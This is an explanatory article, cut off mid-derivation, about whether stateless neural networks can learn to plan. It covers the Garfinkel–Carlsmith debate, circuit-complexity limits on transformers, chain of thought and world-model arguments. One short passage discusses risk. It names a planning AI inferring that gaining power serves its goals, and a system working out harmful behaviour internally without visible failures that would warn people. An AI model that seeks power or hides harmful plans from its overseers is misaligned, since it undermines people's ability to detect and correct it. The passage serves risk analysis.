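# Whether planning and agency can emerge from stateless networks trained end to end, and what evolution needed to produce planning

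## What is disputed, and what the words mean

In artificial intelligence, planning means using predictions about the effects of possible actions to choose an action. In classical planning programs, a programmer wrote out each step for predicting the effects and comparing them. A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Instead of following a written planning procedure, it is trained by an algorithm that adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, until the outputs score well. Researchers disagree about whether the simplest kind of network, which maps an input to an output and carries nothing over to the next input, can learn to plan through training alone. Some expect a large enough network to do so. Others hold that planning needs a reusable model of how actions change the world.

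### AlphaGo with and without its search

One exchange on this question was about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo combines neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. The networks take a board position and give a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who is winning. The search starts from the current position, follows moves that look promising or that it has seldom tried, scores the position it reaches, and passes that score back to the moves that led there. After repeating this many times, the program plays the move it has explored most. It can also play without the search, by running the network once and taking the most probable move.

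Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, used the two versions to explain an objection to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The report concerns systems that use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft. Carlsmith posted their responses in December 2021 as *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and the argument about planning continued in the public comments.

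Garfinkel first stated his view in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He treated planning as a process that uses simulation, rather than the real experience used in ordinary learning, to improve a system's rule for choosing actions. He did not see how a feedforward network (one where information flows only from input to output) could do this once its weights were frozen, however large it was or however long it had trained. His test was whether a system can get better at a task without learning anything new from the world. A person who has to set out on several errands immediately may take a roundabout route, but with a few minutes to think will probably find a shorter one. A feedforward network improves only when learning changes its weights. Garfinkel left open the possibility that a network with even basic recurrence, whose state at each moment depends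 on its state the moment before, might learn to plan.

Carlsmith replied that he cared about how a system reaches a particular decision, whether or not its mapping from inputs to outputs changes. In his view, a network with fixed weights could simulate the results of several actions during a single run and use those results to choose among them. He would call this planning even though the mapping stays the same.

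In the comments, Garfinkel then distinguished two senses of "planning", and much of the dispute depends on the difference. In the loose sense, which is close to Carlsmith's, a system plans when something like a simulation of possible futures helps determine its action. In the strict sense, the system must also be able to improve its decision by thinking longer, without new learning. AlphaGo with its search plans in both senses, since giving it more time should produce better moves. AlphaGo without its search cannot use extra time this way, so Garfinkel concluded that it does not plan in the strict sense. He thought a feedforward network might plan in the loose sense, but only with a huge number of layers. Planning takes many steps in sequence, and the number of layers limits how many steps one run can contain. Eight layers, the figure he used, seemed to him far too few.

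Carlsmith proposed a slightly different test for Garfinkel's sense, which is to present the same situation twice and see whether the system's simulation the first time improves its response the second time. This tests whether a system keeps the results of its thinking. A version of AlphaGo that erased its search tree after every move would fail Carlsmith's test, but it would still play better with more time per move. It would therefore pass the thinking-time test, which is the one that matches Garfinkel's example.

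Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the reviewers, expected more from training. He agreed that eight layers are too few for serious pondering, and noted for comparison that people take seconds or minutes over such thinking, at something like 100 sequential steps per second. A minute of thought would then contain about 6,000 steps. He also granted that AlphaGo's network probably runs no detailed simulations. But if engineers kept making the network bigger and training it for longer, he argued, it would eventually do something of the kind, because the simplest circuit that scores highly would be one that simulates. (A circuit here is a group of units that together carry out one calculation.)

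This argument assumes that the network has room for a simulating circuit, that training favours simple circuits over complicated ones with the same score, and that simulation is the simpler solution. The third assumption has some support in Go, where the rules fit on a page and a list of good replies to every position would be astronomically long. But instead of such a list, a network can learn patterns that cover most of the positions it meets in training, and a large stock of patterns may score well long before a partly formed simulating circuit would be of any use. Garfinkel said he would probably disagree with Kokotajlo, though he had no firm view on whether networks tend towards planning as they get deeper.

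Another commenter doubted that a network would have to reproduce much search. On this view, search mostly corrects the network's value estimates (its forecasts of who will win), and most of the correction comes after examining relatively few positions. Once the estimates are good, search adds little. The commenter cited Andy Jones's measurements of how far extra training can replace search, and added that a designer can easily get more depth by running the same layers several times. If this is right, a network could play very well without search, and its good play would be poor evidence that it simulates anything. *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, a post about the network design behind most language models, argues the other side, using tree search as its example. It claims that any given architecture can perform some kinds of information processing only with an extreme loss of performance.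 A proof that some network could in principle imitate a search would then be weak evidence about the networks that people actually build.

Carlsmith and Garfinkel also cared about planning for different reasons. Carlsmith worried that a system that models the effects of its actions could infer that gaining power would help it reach its objectives, and loose planning is enough for that. Garfinkel stressed that a system could work out harmful behaviour in an internal simulation, without the many visible failures that would warn people if it learned by trial and error in the real world.

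### Computing an answer afresh or learning it in advance

The reply about value estimates relies on a distinction between direct and amortised optimisation. A system optimises directly when it evaluates possible answers to the problem in front of it and picks the best. It has an amortised solution when earlier training has produced a mapping that gives a good answer at once. The term is borrowed from accounting, because the computation done in training is spread over every later use. Eric Jang, whose background is in neural networks for robots, says in *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026) that he has always found it mysterious that a ten-layer network can amortise a simulation reaching so deep into the tree of possible games.

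Many systems combine a trained network with direct optimisation. AlphaGo's network proposes moves and a search checks them, and in its successors the network also trains on the search results. Direct optimisation suits Go unusually well because the rules are known, the moves are discrete, and a bad line of play is often recognisable long before the game ends. When events are partly random, small prediction errors grow with each step, so practical controllers usually replan after each action.

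### A maze solved in two ways

A small maze illustrates the remaining terms. Rooms A, B and C lie in a row from west to east, and the exit X lies east of C. A longer route leads south from B to room D, east through E to F, and north from F to the exit. An agent starts in A. It can try to move in any of four directions, and it stays where it is if it moves into a wall.

An agent can solve the maze with a stored table that gives an action for each room, such as "go east" in A, B and C. A rule that gives an action for each situation is called a policy. The agent can fill in the table by trial and error, which researchers call model-free learning because no part of the design predicts where a move leads. If the door between C and the exit then closes, the agent keeps following the table to C and east into the closed door until new trials overwrite the old entries.

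The other way is to store what the moves do. A dynamics model is a function *f* that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, so *f*(B, south) = D. A design that includes one is model-based. The function takes a room as input and outputs a room, so each prediction can be the next input, as in *f*(*f*(B, south), east) = E. An agent that has walked from B to D on one day and from D to E on another can predict the whole walk without having made it. A model with this property is composable. A function that predicted only "nearer the exit" or "farther from the exit" would not be composable, because its output is not a room and cannot be the next input.

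A chain of predicted states is a rollout. Search means generating several sequences of actions, evaluating their rollouts and choosing one. While the door at C is open, the agent can search all 4³ = 64 sequences of three moves, and exactly one, east three times, reaches the exit. When the door closes, the agent has to correct one entry in its model, to *f*(C, east) = C, and after that no sequence of three moves reaches the exit. A search through the 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of five moves finds the way round. The agent learns nothing about the maze between the two searches. It finds the new route only by computing for longer, which is what planning in the strict sense requires, whereas more computing time would not change the table's answer.

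The contrast is less clear with a neural network. A network could take the agent's room and a list of open doors as input and give a move as output. This maze has seven doors and six rooms besides the exit, so there are 2⁷ × 6 = 768 possible inputs, and a network could memorise them all. A maze with a hundred doors has about 10³⁰ combinations of open and closed doors, too many for any table. A network that reliably solved such mazes would need some general method. It might trace paths through the maze in its internal activations, which would be latent planning, meaning planning that happens inside the network without being written out. Or it might use cues that worked in most of its training mazes, such as the compass direction of the exit. Its moves on familiar mazes may look the same in either case.

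### What a network carries from one step to the next

The maze network is a stateless function, meaning that its output, *y* = *f*(*x*), depends only on the current input and not on earlier calls. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and every pass goes through the same number of layers.

A recurrent network keeps an internal state *h* and updates it at each step from the previous state and the new input: *h*ₜ = *g*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ). It can compute for extra steps before it acts, even without new information. It could therefore meet the strict definition if it learned during training to do something useful with those steps.

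Ordinary language models don't fit either description exactly. In a single pass, the network takes the text so far and computes probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The network is stateless, but the text serves as the loop's memory. (Most systems also store intermediate results to save work, but they could recompute all of these from the text.) A model that writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, and reads it back before answering can take more sequential steps than it has layers. Garfinkel's objection to feedforward networks therefore applies to a single pass but not to the loop. AlphaGo with its search also runs a stateless network inside a loop, but programmers wrote the loop's procedure, and its memory is a tree of positions.

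### Planning and agency

Agency is the capacity to pursue a goal by choosing actions for their expected effects and changing them when circumstances change. A system can plan without having agency, as route-finding software does, and Carlsmith wanted to exclude systems that only generate plans from the category his report covered. Purposeful behaviour can also arise without planning. Garfinkel observed that learning from enough real experience can in principle produce any policy that planning can. For example, a chess program that plays enough games will learn to protect its queen, even if it never looks ahead.

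Philosophers differ widely on what agency requires. Demanding definitions restrict it to persons, or to beings that are conscious or have reasons for what they do. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, uses a thin notion that requires the mechanism behind an action to belong to the agent, but doesn't require explicit intentions or reasons. He argues that an agent comes to own this mechanism only through learning.

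The artificial agent that Räz examines is projective simulation, a small learning program that H. J. Briegel introduced in 2012. In its simplest form, the program learns to block an attacker by associating the attacker's signals with moves. Briegel distinguished a reflex circuit, even one modified by learning, from an agent that can "think for a while" before it acts. He held that such an agent must be able to recall memories without immediately triggering a movement. This distinction is close to Garfinkel's, although Briegel was writing about animals and simple artificial agents rather than the dispute over large networks.

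The dispute involves three questions. The first is whether a stateless function can represent planning at all and, if so, how much depth that takes. The second is whether end-to-end training, which adjusts all the weights together to improve one final objective, will find the planning solution when the network can represent it, or will instead find rules of thumb that score as well. The third is whether planning needs a composable dynamics model, as the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun maintains, or whether a network can choose well in unfamiliar situations without one.

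## Theory: what a single forward pass can compute

Long before large neural networks existed, AI researchers argued about whether a stored mapping could replace planning. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed that robots in unpredictable surroundings should carry "universal plans", which specify in advance what to do in every situation. Matthew Ginsberg objected in 1989 that such a plan would usually be too big to store.

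### The counting argument against universal plans

Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* defines a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately, which excludes actions such as "stop and think". If the agent has *n* yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings can occur, there are 2ⁿ possible situations. Thirty sensors give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

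A table with a billion rows might still have a compact description, so Ginsberg also counted circuits. If a plan only decides whether to act, it gives one of two answers in each of the 2ⁿ situations that *n* binary sensors can distinguish, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible plans. Three sensors allow 2⁸ = 256 plans, and five allow 2³², more than four billion. But *g* logic gates can form at most 16ᵍ(*g* + *n*)²ᵍ⁺¹ different circuits, because each gate has one of 16 types and each connection starts from one of the *g* gates or *n* sensors. This number grows much more slowly than the number of plans. Ginsberg concluded that a typical plan needs on the order of 2ⁿ gates, so its circuit is hardly more compact than the table.

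He gave chess as an example. A human player who attacks the opponent's queen needn't plan for the opponent leaving it there, since the game would then be easy to win. A universal plan needs an answer to every reply, including bad ones. Moving one piece by one square can also change the best move completely, so table entries for similar positions may have little in common.

Ginsberg therefore held that an agent must do some of its reasoning when it acts. He suggested that cognitive behaviour differs from other behaviour in that an agent can improve it with more mental effort. This is very close to Garfinkel's strict sense of planning. But he granted that designers can prepare an agent for all the reasonably likely situations. Such an agent must either replan when something unlikely happens or remain permanently limited in what it can do.

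### Replies from Chapman and Schoppers

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the proof concerns arbitrary functions. The same reasoning would imply that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that makes them much easier than the average function.

One of Ginsberg's hard cases was to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies a stack of blocks, and demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Its decision circuit has only 152 gates. The program moves a few visual markers around the scene. To free a block, it moves a marker to the top of the pile, puts the top block on the table, and repeats this until the block is clear. It never represents which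 blocks were in the way, so it treats a vast number of arrangements alike.

Blockhead is weaker evidence for stateless functions than its gate count suggests. Its markers keep their positions from one step to the next, so the program has memory. Chapman gave this as a second reason why the counting argument did not apply. The 152 gates also exclude the visual system, which in the demonstration read block positions directly from the simulation. Chapman thought systems of this kind were good at getting around in the world and bad at solving problems, and he accepted that many tasks require people to make plans.

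Schoppers defended universal plans as a way of using more memory to save time. In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989), he described them as stored responses to whole classes of situations. He later calculated in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) that a world of *N* blocks has about *N* to the power *N* states, while his plans for it grow only as *N*³. For nine blocks, that means 387 million states but a plan size of 729, ignoring constant factors. The plans are smaller because their rules use variables, so a rule such as "if something is on block *x*, remove it" works for every block. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989), Ginsberg found some common ground with his critics by distinguishing plans that cover all situations from plans that mostly store the results of earlier planning. Researchers now call the second kind an amortised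 solution.

A trained network can be similarly compact. Suppose its task is to report whether more than half of 30 lamps are on. A table needs 2³⁰ rows, but a single unit with 30 equal weights can add up its inputs and compare the sum with 15.5. This also gives the right answer for combinations that never appeared in training. The counting argument rules out a network of reasonable size that stores an arbitrary response to every input, but a useful policy may be far from arbitrary.

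In 1996, however, Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, proved a limit for planning problems in which each action has explicit conditions and effects. For some of these problems, no universal plan can reach the goal whenever it is reachable while keeping both its size and running time within a polynomial of the problem's size. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, which most complexity theorists believe.

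The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a planning problem. Some actions set *n* variables to true or false, others mark the conditions that those values satisfy, and the agent can reach the goal only if the puzzle has a solution. No solution needs more than 8*n*³ + 2*n* actions, so the difficulty doesn't come from long plans. The result holds however the designer obtained the plan, so more training cannot overcome it. Speed and small size are each easy to achieve alone, since an enormous decision tree can be fast and a small program can replan before every move if it has enough time. But a conventional planner with only polynomial time per move also fails on these problems, so an argument against feedforward networks in particular has to rest on their depth instead of this theorem.

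### Fixed depth and the class TC⁰

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes a sequence of tokens through a fixed number of layers. Each layer first uses attention to combine information from different positions in the sequence, then processes each position separately. A layer can handle all positions at the same time, which makes training on parallel hardware fast. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that theorists have largely settled on circuits as the right comparison for this kind of computation. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is how many steps must happen one after another.

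TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input gets longer, and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length. The circuits may use threshold gates, which check whether at least *k* of their inputs are 1. The lamp problem is in TC⁰ because one threshold gate can solve it for any number of lamps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the network's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough for one position to store a pointer to any other. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical.

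The limits implied by this result depend on conjectures. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If it is, as most theorists expect, no fixed-depth transformer can solve systems of linear equations exactly at every size, or always determine whether a set of if-then rules is consistent. Merrill and Sabharwal also list AI planning among the problems these transformers can't solve, but that is less informative than it seems, because no known fast algorithm of any kind solves the general planning problem.

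Graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network, such as two rooms in a maze, is more relevant to the dispute. A simple program with a loop can solve it by spreading out from the start and marking each room it reaches. If standard conjectures hold, no fixed-depth transformer can solve it for graphs of every size.

These limits apply to exact answers as inputs grow without bound. A particular transformer might still solve every maze up to a certain size, or most mazes of any size. The maximum size depends on how many moves each layer can cover.

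### Covering sixteen steps in four operations

Even given Garfinkel's point about depth, a network can look ahead more moves than it has layers, for example by using repeated squaring.

Suppose a table *R*₁ has a row and a column for every room in a maze. The entry *R*₁(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the agent can get from room *i* to room *j* in at most one move, and 0 otherwise. In a second table, *R*₂(*i*, *j*) is 1 if some room *k* has *R*₁(*i*, *k*) = 1 and *R*₁(*k*, *j*) = 1, so *R*₂ marks every pair of rooms at most two moves apart. Computing *R*₂ is the same as squaring *R*₁ as a matrix, with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition. Squaring *R*₂ joins two routes of up to two moves each and gives *R*₄. Two more squarings give *R*₈ and *R*₁₆. Four squarings therefore cover 16 moves, and ten cover 1,024.

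In the small maze with the door at C closed, the way out is A–B–D–E–F–X. *R*₂ contains the pairs A–D and D–F, *R*₄ combines them into A–F, and *R*₈ contains A–X. The procedure can also be used to choose actions if the entries hold the shortest distances found so far, and each squaring adds distances and keeps the smallest sum. The same three squarings then give the distance between every pair of rooms, and the agent can move to the neighbouring room closest to the exit.

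A program that follows one route at a time only has to remember the current room, but repeated squaring has to store all *n*² pairs of rooms. For each pair, it checks *n* possible rooms in between, which makes *n*³ checks in all. The small maze has seven rooms including the exit, so it has 49 pairs and needs 343 checks. A world described by 30 yes-or-no features has 2⁶⁰ pairs of states, about 10¹⁸. Go and chess have too many positions to list, so a network could use this method only if it grouped them into a much smaller number of abstract states.

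*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows how a transformer could carry out repeated squaring. The input lists the *n*² entries of the first table, followed by *n*³ blank tokens that serve as working space. The network then repeats a pair of layers. One layer checks each combination of three points in the graph, and the other gathers the results for each pair of points. The construction needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up, so 32 layers are enough for a graph with 128 points, and 80 are enough for one with 2.1 billion. The number of layers grows only logarithmically with the number of points, but the number of blank tokens grows with its cube. The larger graph would need about 10²⁸ of them. Even the smaller one needs about 2.1 million, while Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real transformer's input limit.

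A similar shortcut works for predicting where a known sequence of moves will end. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states that changes state as it reads symbols. If the states are rooms and the symbols are moves, running the automaton gives a rollout. Each move is a function that maps each room to the next, and the functions for two successive moves can be combined into one. Combining neighboring functions in pairs reduces sixteen functions to eight, then four, then two, then one, in four rounds.

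Liu and colleagues had shown in 2023 that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length can do this. Their construction needed an unusual architecture and different weights for each length. Merrill and Sabharwal removed both restrictions by repeating one block of layers with fixed weights. If the layers can differ, 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers are enough, which is 45 for 1,024 moves.

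These shortcuts weaken the argument from depth, but only for computations whose steps combine in this way. Thirteen doublings would cover the 6,000 steps in Kokotajlo's minute of human thought, but nobody knows whether human thinking can be compressed like this. If another widely held conjecture is true, logarithmic depth is not enough for some problems in P, such as working out the output of a given logic circuit. Extra width does not make up for missing depth either, since Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the length of the input.

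### How written steps add serial computation

Within one pass of a language model, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. When the model writes a chain of thought and reads it back, results from the last layer return to the first. A hundred written tokens therefore allow roughly a hundred times as many sequential layers of computation as a single pass. To solve a maze, the model can list the rooms it has reached and use that list to find the next ones.

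Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, used circuit complexity to explain why writing out intermediate steps helps transformers with tasks such as evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving linear equations. But if the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer remains within TC⁰, because there are few enough possible texts for a shallow circuit to check them all in parallel. For example, with two possible tokens and log₂ *n* steps, there are only *n* texts.

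With a polynomial number of written tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), according to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). In a related result for networks with finite precision, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that a constant number of layers, with enough written steps, can solve problems that would otherwise need a number of layers proportional to the number of steps. In principle, then, a transformer run in a loop can do whatever an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time, including finding routes through mazes of any size.

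A designer can also run the same layers repeatedly before the network produces any output. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such a looped transformer can reproduce any deterministic chain-of-thought computation in the same number of rounds. When both methods are limited to a logarithmic number of steps, looping is stronger, because it can solve graph connectivity, as the squaring construction shows, and chain of thought cannot, under the usual conjectures. Each round of squaring updates every pair of rooms at once, but a single token can carry very little of that information forward. A looped network is recurrent, so it belongs to the class that Garfinkel thought might learn to plan.

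### From existence to training

Some people cite the universal approximation theorem to argue that a feedforward network will acquire any ability, given enough scale. The theorem guarantees that for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error above zero, some network with a single layer between input and output stays within that margin across the whole range. If a perfect planner's choices form such a function, some network can imitate them.

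But the theorem puts no limit on the network's width. With yes-or-no inputs, we can build the network by giving each situation its own unit, which responds only to that situation and passes on a stored answer. This is Ginsberg's table in network form, and it needs about a billion units for 30 features. We can't infer from the existence of such a network whether one of practical size would simulate anything.

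Proving that a suitable network exists also does not show that training will find it. Someone writing the proof can choose the weights directly, with full knowledge of the function, but training has to reach them through small changes that improve the score on examples, and it may settle on a rule of thumb instead. The same limitation applies to the proof that 32 layers can hold a solution for 128 points. The negative results are limited too, because a network that cannot solve a problem exactly may still do well on most cases, as single-pass chess networks do.

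Training does sometimes find an efficient solution. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on a difficult automaton problem, the depth they needed grew by about 4.8 layers for each doubling of the sequence length, close to the 4 layers in the theoretical construction. However, the training data gave the correct state after every symbol. A network that learns only from whether it reached the exit isn't given the correct intermediate states.

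## The argument that planning needs a composable dynamics model

A network that learns only from whether it reached the exit may still do well in the mazes it trained on. Those who think that planning needs a dynamics model ask how it will do when the goal or the maze is new. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A capable agent will meet goals and situations that call for sequences of actions it has never carried out.
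2. A policy gives good actions only for the combinations of goal and situation that its training covered.
3. An agent can apply a one-step dynamics model to the model's own predictions, and so work out sequences it has never tried.
4. An agent that copes with new goals therefore needs a composable dynamics model and some way of searching through the sequences.

Most people accept that new goals call for new sequences and that a composable model can supply them. They disagree about whether training confines a policy in this way, and about what "needs" means in the conclusion. It could mean that any capable agent will have learned the dynamics somehow, or that a designer has to build in a separate component to predict them.

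### Four hundred entries or ten thousand

Suppose a building has 100 rooms and an agent can try four moves in each. A dynamics model needs one entry for each room and move, or 400 in total. A policy for one fixed goal needs only 100 entries, one for each room. But a policy that can reach any room from any other needs an entry for each pair of current room and goal, which makes 100 × 100 = 10,000.

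The difference matters more when something changes. Suppose the rooms form a ring, numbered clockwise from 1 to 100, so that two of the four moves always lead into a wall. The agent takes the shorter way round, and goes clockwise if both ways are equally long. Now the door from room 100 to room 1 jams for anyone coming from room 100. This makes one entry in the model wrong, but in the policy it makes every entry whose route led through that door wrong. If the goal is *d* rooms clockwise from the start, the route goes through the door for *d* of the 100 starting rooms. Clockwise routes are 1 to 50 rooms long, so the policy has 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 entries to relearn.

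The smaller table takes more lookups to use. A search that spreads out from the current room and never examines an entry twice may need up to 400, while the policy needs one.

These figures describe tables, but a network can be much more compact, like the single unit that counts lamps. All 10,000 policy entries for the intact ring follow from one rule: go clockwise if the goal is at most 50 rooms ahead, and counterclockwise otherwise. A network could learn this rule from a fraction of the cases and get the rest right. If it also received the state of every door as input and trained on rings with different doors jammed, it could learn to avoid jammed doors too. How far a policy network generalises therefore depends on the regularities it has learned, so the argument has to rest on the empirical claim that in complicated worlds, the dynamics are easier to learn than a rule that directly gives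 good actions for every goal.

One reason to expect this, given in *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025), is that very different situations share the same mechanics. A scuba diver has learned how a body moves when it weighs very little, which would probably help with walking on the Moon, even though the diver has never practised any of the movements a moonwalk requires.

### How prediction errors accumulate

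Errors also accumulate when a model chains predictions. If each step of a rollout is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a 50-step rollout has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of being entirely right, and a 100-step rollout has about a 37% chance. To raise the chance for 50 steps to 95%, the model has to be right about 99.9% of the time at each step.

Whether this matters depends on the kind of error. A wrong prediction about a door's colour doesn't affect the route, but a wrong prediction about which room comes next can lead the rollout into situations absent from the model's training data, where its accuracy may be far below 99%. Errors in later predictions do less harm if the agent replans after every action, because it uses those predictions only to choose its next move. Longer steps also help. A model that could predict the result of a ten-room walk in a single step, with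 the same 99% accuracy, would cover 50 rooms in five predictions and be right about 95% of the time.

### LeCun's version

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised just over $1 billion to build AI around learned world models. He made his case in an April 2026 lecture, which Brown University reported in *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His definition of a world model matches that of a dynamics model, and he said an agent can use one to plan. He said almost none of today's "agentic" systems, which take actions in the world, can predict the outcomes of their actions, and he called this "a very bad way to produce an action".

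LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that predicting the next word, as language models do, works very well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He argued that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, he said, but nobody has yet built a car that can drive itself under all conditions. This comparison shows that people need little practice to learn to drive, but it doesn't show why. A teenager starts lessons with more than fifteen years of experience of moving about and watching things move. LeCun would say that those years built a world model, but they could also have trained many good habits.

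The design he favors is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. One network condenses an observation into a list of numbers, and a second predicts the list for the next observation, given the action. Because the system doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can leave out details that nobody could forecast, such as the movement of leaves in the wind. The News International, in *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, describes AMI's models similarly, as a way to set aside the noise in sensor data.

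One objection to language models, associated with LeCun, also applies to his own approach. As summarised in the Financial Express article *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble to give AI common sense*, the objection is that errors accumulate exponentially when a model writes one token at a time. With 99.9% accuracy per token, only 37% of 1,000-token answers would be free of errors. But the objection assumes that a wrong token does lasting damage, and a language model that reads back its own reasoning can sometimes correct a mistake. If accumulating errors were enough to rule out language models, they would also rule out long rollouts in a learned dynamics model.

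### Whether language models already contain dynamics models

The opinion paper *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) argues that language models are already world models, though very restricted ones. The state is the text so far, the action is to add a token, and the next state is the longer text. This fits the formal definition, but the resulting dynamics model is trivial. It predicts that adding "sat" to "the cat" gives "the cat sat", but nothing about cats. Dubois acknowledges that all the content is in the choice of token.

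His better argument is that tokens are only the interface, and that the knowledge is in the activations. When researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, they could read the position of the pieces from its activations with more than 99% accuracy, although it had never received a picture of the board. This is evidence against the view that such networks learn only surface patterns in text. But besides representing the current position, a planner needs to predict how a move will change it.

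Text does contain information about changes of this kind. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes policies and dynamics models as making different predictions about the same stream of events. A policy predicts the next action, a dynamics model predicts its result, and an inverse model predicts which action caused an observed change. Next-token training can teach all of these, depending on the text. A network has to predict the effect of an action to continue "She let go of the glass and it", and has to infer an action from its effect to continue "The glass lay in pieces because she had". A language model could learn about dynamics this way, but it remains unclear how accurate that knowledge is and how accurate it stays over many steps.

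*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) takes a position between LeCun and his critics, proposing that language models imitate the compressed picture of the world that people use when they think and write, rather than the physical world itself. On this view, a language model might be good at predicting what happens when someone breaks a promise but bad at predicting what happens when someone tips a half-full bucket, because people write down much more of what matters about the promise.

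Dubois shares LeCun's goal of systems that plan with a model of actions and their effects while adjusting to feedback, and he accepts that current language models cannot do this. But he expects researchers to get there gradually, for example by training networks to predict several tokens at once or to predict their own next internal state. The data would be the hardest thing to change. He estimates that there are about 10¹³ tokens of text to train on, but only about 10⁹ recorded examples that link an action to the observations before and after it.

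Xing and colleagues accept the composability argument but reject LeCun's design. They propose a system called PAN, which includes an enhanced language model and is trained by comparing its predictions with actual observations. They would use PAN to generate simulated experience for training an agent by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). An agent trained this way might never use the model when it acts, so a designer can build a dynamics model and still get an agent that doesn't plan.

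### A theorem about generally capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good enough at enough multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design or training. They had asked whether an agent could become generally capable without an internal model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a robot doesn't need one if it keeps looking around, because the world is its own best model.

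The older "good regulator" theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) sounds similar but establishes much less. It counts a deterministic policy as a model of the world, which could include a policy that takes the same action in every state. Richens and colleagues require a model to approximate the transition probabilities, which describe how likely a given action in a given state is to lead to each possible next state.

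The agent in the theorem is a function that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A stateless network qualifies if it receives the whole history as input. The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent always observes the true state and never chooses at random.

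A simple goal is to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Composite goals combine simple goals in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either carrying out a series of repairs or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

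The theorem measures performance by regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the agent has a maximum failure rate δ, its chance of achieving any goal up to a certain depth is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent succeeds at least 72% of the time.

### Recovering a probability from an agent's choices

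For example, a door might open on half of all attempts. An observer can watch the agent's choices but doesn't know how often the door opens. To find out, the observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives, both of which require it to try the door 100 times after its first move. If the agent moves north first, the door must open at most *k* times. If it moves south first, the door must open more than *k* times. There is no deadline, and the agent can always get back to the door, so its chance of success depends only on how often the door opens.

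The observer repeats the question with *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. When *k* is small, the agent should go south, because the door will almost certainly open more than *k* times. When *k* is 100, it should go north, because the door cannot open more than 100 times. A perfect agent switches from south to north at the median number of openings, which here is 50. The observer divides 50 by 100 to get 0.5, the probability that the door opens. The observer recovers the whole dynamics model by doing this for every combination of state, action and next state, without looking inside the agent.

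An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only by a limited amount. Let *p* be the true probability and *N* the number of attempts. The number of successes has a mean of *Np* and a standard deviation of √(*Np*(1 − *p*)). The proof shows that the switch can be no more than 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the mean. Each attempt involves two sub-goals, which are to try the door and to get a particular result, and the first move adds one more. A goal with *N* attempts therefore has depth *n* = 2*N* + 1. Dividing the distance by *N* and writing the result in terms of depth gives the published bound on the error of the estimate *p̂*:

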